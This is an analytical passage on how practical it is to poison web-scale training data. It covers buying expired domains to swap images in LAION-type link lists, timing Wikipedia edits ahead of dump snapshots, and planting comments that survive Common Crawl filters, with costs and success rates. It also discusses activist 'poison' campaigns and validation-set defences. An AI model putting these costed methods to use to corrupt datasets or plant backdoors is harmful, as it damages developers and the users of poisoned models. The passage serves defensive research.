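The experiments described so far start with a set amount of poison, such as 3% of an image dataset or 250 documents, and measure the damage. An outsider first has to get that much poison into the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how much of several widely used datasets an outsider could have controlled, and at what price. For $1,000, an outsider could have controlled less than 1% of each dataset. That is enough for some targeted attacks and backdoors, but well below the shares used in most experiments on indiscriminate poisoning.

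### Links whose content can change

Many large image datasets are only lists of links. LAION-5B, for example, has 5.85 billion entries, each with a web address and a caption, and anyone training on it has to download the images. Whoever controls an address can put a different image there after the list is published. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of attack split-view poisoning.

The simplest way to corrupt a scraped dataset is to buy expired domain names. When a site's owner stops paying for its domain, anyone can register it and choose what appears at each of its URLs. The attacker doesn't need to know when someone will download the dataset, because every later download gets the new images. But the attacker can't change the captions, because they are stored in the dataset's list of image URLs.

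The table gives some of Carlini and colleagues' figures, from 2022 and 2023. The last two datasets consist of celebrities' faces.

| Dataset | Year | Links | On expired domains | Share that $1,000 could buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (part of LAION-5B) | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
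| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones have them too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out, an attacker could already have controlled 0.1% of its data by buying $1,000 worth of expired domains.

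To check that people still download these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error instead of an image. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for domains that had changed both owner and images, and found no sign that anyone had used the attack. The one suspicious domain in an older dataset, CC-3M, belonged to a speculator who used it to show advertisements.

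The main fix is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Six of the datasets now include hashes, and the most popular download tool has an option to check them. But three datasets released after the first version of the paper had none. Checking hashes also rejects images that have changed harmlessly, such as when a website resizes its pictures. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

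### The price of 3%

Carlini and colleagues estimate that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for a year. Lu quotes the same number of images for LAION-5B, where it would be only about 0.0007% of the dataset. Poisoning 3% of LAION-5B would require about 175 million images, more than 4,000 times as many.

At the same price per image, 175 million images would cost about $260,000, which a well-funded attacker could afford. Finding enough images to buy would be harder. Carlini and colleagues' figures for the three parts of LAION-5B add up to about 24 million images on expired domains, a seventh of what the attacker needs, and not all of those domains were for sale. The price per image also rises once the cheapest domains are gone. For LAION-400M, spending about 17 times as much bought only about five times as many images.

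Lu randomly sampled 50,000 images from LAION-5B over eight rounds and found that about a third of the links had expired, which would be nearly two billion across the whole dataset. Some of these links may be on domains that nobody can buy, because the owner deleted the image or reorganised the site but kept the domain. Carlini and colleagues reported a much smaller supply, but they counted only domains that no longer existed. They also did their count earlier, so more domains may have lapsed since.

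This calculation is of limited use for judging current risks because, as Lu reports, LAION-5B became unavailable to the public after an investigation found child sexual abuse material in it.

A 3% budget may also be wrong for a dataset this size. Experiments with 60,000 training images or fewer commonly use it, but no one has shown that serious damage requires that much poison. Gradient canceling lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.73 points at ε = 3% and 16.40 points at 10%. If the damage shrank in proportion to the budget, 0.0007% poison would lower accuracy by about 0.003 points. A power law through the two measured drops would predict about 4 points. Neither extrapolation is reliable, because 0.0007% is more than 4,000 times smaller than 3%.

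Other differences suggest that a web-scale attacker would need more poison. Larger training sets seem harder to poison at the same ratio, and an attacker who buys a domain has to use the captions that come with it.

A targeted attack needs far less corrupted data than an indiscriminate one. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP-type model on it. They replaced only images that had suitable captions and were on domains an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. The model then gave a particular image the attacker's chosen label in 60% of trials. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter flag a particular image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. The $60 budget would buy control of about 40 times as many images as either attack used.

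### Snapshots of an editable site

Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site, so developers who train on it use the copies it publishes regularly. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a copy made before they do keeps the vandalised text permanently. An attacker can exploit this by editing an article just before it is copied, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

English Wikipedia starts a copy of its articles on the 1st and 20th of each month and works through them in a fixed order at a steady rate. Using earlier copies, Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when a given article would be copied to within about 30 minutes. In 18 months of past edits, they found that about 32% of those later reversed had stayed up for more than an hour.

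Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimate that 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the copy of Wikipedia. At that rate, an attacker would have to edit every article to poison 6.5% of the copy, and they expect Wikipedia's blocks and limits on editing to prevent anything close to that. Getting 250 poisoned articles into the copy would take about 3,800 well-timed edits.

The effect of poisoned Wikipedia articles depends on Wikipedia's share of the training data. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an older language model, so poisoning 6.5% of it could have affected about 5% of the text. It makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset for pre-training language models, so the same 6.5% would be about 0.004% of the documents.

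Carlini and colleagues suggest copying Wikipedia articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimate would protect 89.5% of articles from a randomly timed malicious edit. Another option is to hold each copy for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. The researchers notified Wikipedia about both ideas but don't report whether it adopted them.

### Comments on other people's websites

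Most pre-training text comes from ordinary web pages. Common Crawl, which regularly copies a large part of the public web, supplies 97% of Dolma 3's documents. An attacker can't buy or edit most of those pages but may be able to comment on them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often such a comment would reach a training dataset.

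They followed the comments through three stages, replacing real comments in stored copies of pages so as not to post anything on live websites:

1. **Finding a place to comment.** Among 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments.
2. **Extracting the text.** Dataset builders strip out menus and other page furniture. The planted comment survived this on 71.9% of pages.
3. **Filtering.** Only 28.8% of the remaining pages passed rules on features such as length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed a test for English text, and 47.1% of the rest passed a quality test. Together, the filters kept about 5.5%.

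Multiplying the rates for the three stages gives 0.13% of all pages. About 4% of the comments an attacker managed to post would end up in the dataset, so getting 250 in would take about 6,300 posted comments. Graf and colleagues give a higher figure, 100,000 to a million pages, because they assume the attacker tries pages without first checking whether they accept comments.

The 0.13% figure may be too high for an automated attack, because in Graf and colleagues' wider survey only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. If an attacker used only those pages, the figure would be about 0.03%. The filters came from a single open dataset, and commercial developers may use stricter or looser ones.

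A page with a planted comment is also mostly clean text. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, whereas Souly and colleagues' 250 documents had about 420,000 tokens altogether. To match that, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments and would have to post more than 200,000. It isn't clear whether the number of documents or the amount of text matters more when each comment is this short. For indiscriminate poisoning, the comments would fall far short of a 3% share by either measure.

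Attackers have little room to raise the survival rate by writing better comments. Pages passed the filters 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with planted ones, so most of the losses were not caused by the poison. When Graf and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite the planted comments using feedback from the filters, survival did not significantly improve.

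The type of poison has more effect on whether it survives if the developer also uses a language model to rewrite web text in a cleaner style. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters. Gibberish paired with a trigger, the kind of poison Souly and colleagues used, survived in only 1.2% of documents. With poison meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the harmful content survived 70% of the time, but the trigger survived only 6.7% of the time. Fluent claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents.

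Graf and colleagues then trained models on text containing such claims, for example that Citroën is better than Renault. The largest model had 1.3 billion weights. With 0.001% of its training tokens poisoned (about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments), it favored the attacker's brand in 63.7% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. But after further training on clean instructions, the difference fell from 11.2 points to 2.3. The triggered commands in Hu and colleagues' experiments survived clean training much better.

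An attacker could not get text into a scraped dataset by buying advertisements instead of posting comments. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots and found no advertiser's text that a crawler would capture, because the advertisements load separately from the page.

Comments are easier to deal with than most web text because they usually occupy a recognisable part of the page. Developers could remove them or filter them separately, but would lose some useful writing. Common Crawl as a whole has no equally simple fix. Carlini and colleagues point out that it has no trusted earlier version to check against, and that pages can legitimately change in any way. They suggest trusting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control more of them.

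### Campaigns against AI crawlers

Some people openly want to do broad damage. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a project started in January 2026 whose website reads, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." The project gives website owners links to poisoned data, which they can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to follow. An unnamed source told *The Register* that the data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs, and that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

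Landymore reports no measured effect on any model. He says it is unclear how many sites will take part and whether AI companies can easily filter the data out. The project promises a "practically endless" supply, but the amount that reaches a model depends on how much the crawlers collect and the filters keep. Poisoning 1% of a 10-trillion-token dataset would take 100 billion tokens of faulty code. The code also seems not to be optimised against a particular model. Halder and colleagues studied random corruption and found that, in larger models, reducing the poisoned share reduced the harm at least proportionally.

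A larger group has formed around r/poison, a Reddit forum about data poisoning that gained 46,000 followers between January and August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Misinformation groups of this kind once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The error probably did not come from training. Search summaries generally draw on pages found when someone asks a question, so a false post can appear in one without changing the model's weights.

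TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says the movement aims to make these models useless and warns of a huge risk of collateral damage. Small developers may be more at risk than the intended targets, because the same amount of poison makes up a larger share of a small dataset and small developers have fewer people to check their data.

### What a validation set can catch

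If a poisoning campaign made a model generally worse, the developer would probably notice. Suppose a classifier is normally 95% accurate and the developer tests it on 10,000 clean images held out from training. The measured accuracy would typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points because of the random choice of test images. A drop of 13.73 points would be obvious, and even a one-point drop would be worth investigating.

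The developer can then discard the run, or go back to weights saved before the problem appeared, so users never receive the damaged model. The attack still wastes the developer's time and computing power, which is a significant loss in a large pre-training run. The poison also stays in the dataset, because the developer can't tell from a fall in accuracy which items caused it.

The same test provides almost no evidence about narrow attacks, because getting one particular image misclassified lowers measured accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, and a backdoor need not lower it at all.

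Even for broad attacks, the check depends on the validation data being clean. Developers often set aside a random part of the scraped data for validation, which then contains the same share of poison as the training set. If the model's accuracy is a on clean items and b on poisoned ones, the developer measures

$$(1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\, b$$

Suppose poisoning has lowered a from 95% to 90%, and the model gives the attacker's label to every poisoned item, so b is 100%. If 3% of the validation set is poisoned, the developer measures 90.3% accuracy and still sees most of the drop. If half of it is poisoned, the developer measures 95% and sees no drop.

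Unlearnable examples are the extreme case. If every image in the dataset is perturbed, a network could score nearly 100% on held-out images from the same dataset and still fail on ordinary photographs.

Average accuracy can also hide a severe drop on a small part of the data. If 1% of the validation images belong to one class and accuracy on that class falls from 95% to 45%, overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point.

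In languages with little text online, poisoning takes fewer pages and is harder to detect. If a language has 10,000 pages in the dataset, an attacker can poison 3% of them with only 300 pages, which would hardly affect an average over all languages. Wikipedia also tends to make up more of the training text in languages other than English. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 22 of the 35 other language editions they studied were easier to poison than the English one, with success rates of up to 25.3%. Validation text from the same few sites may contain the same poison.

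Specialist image datasets can be small. In Lu, Yang and colleagues' experiment with microscope images, 3% of the data was only 150 images. An outsider may find it harder to add images to a hospital's own data than to a public website, but would need to add very few.

Developers can deal with much of this by testing each language or class separately on data from a source that the scraper does not use. A test set of 1,000 hand-checked items is large enough to reveal a five-point drop from an expected accuracy of 95%, because the typical error in the measured accuracy is about 0.7 points.
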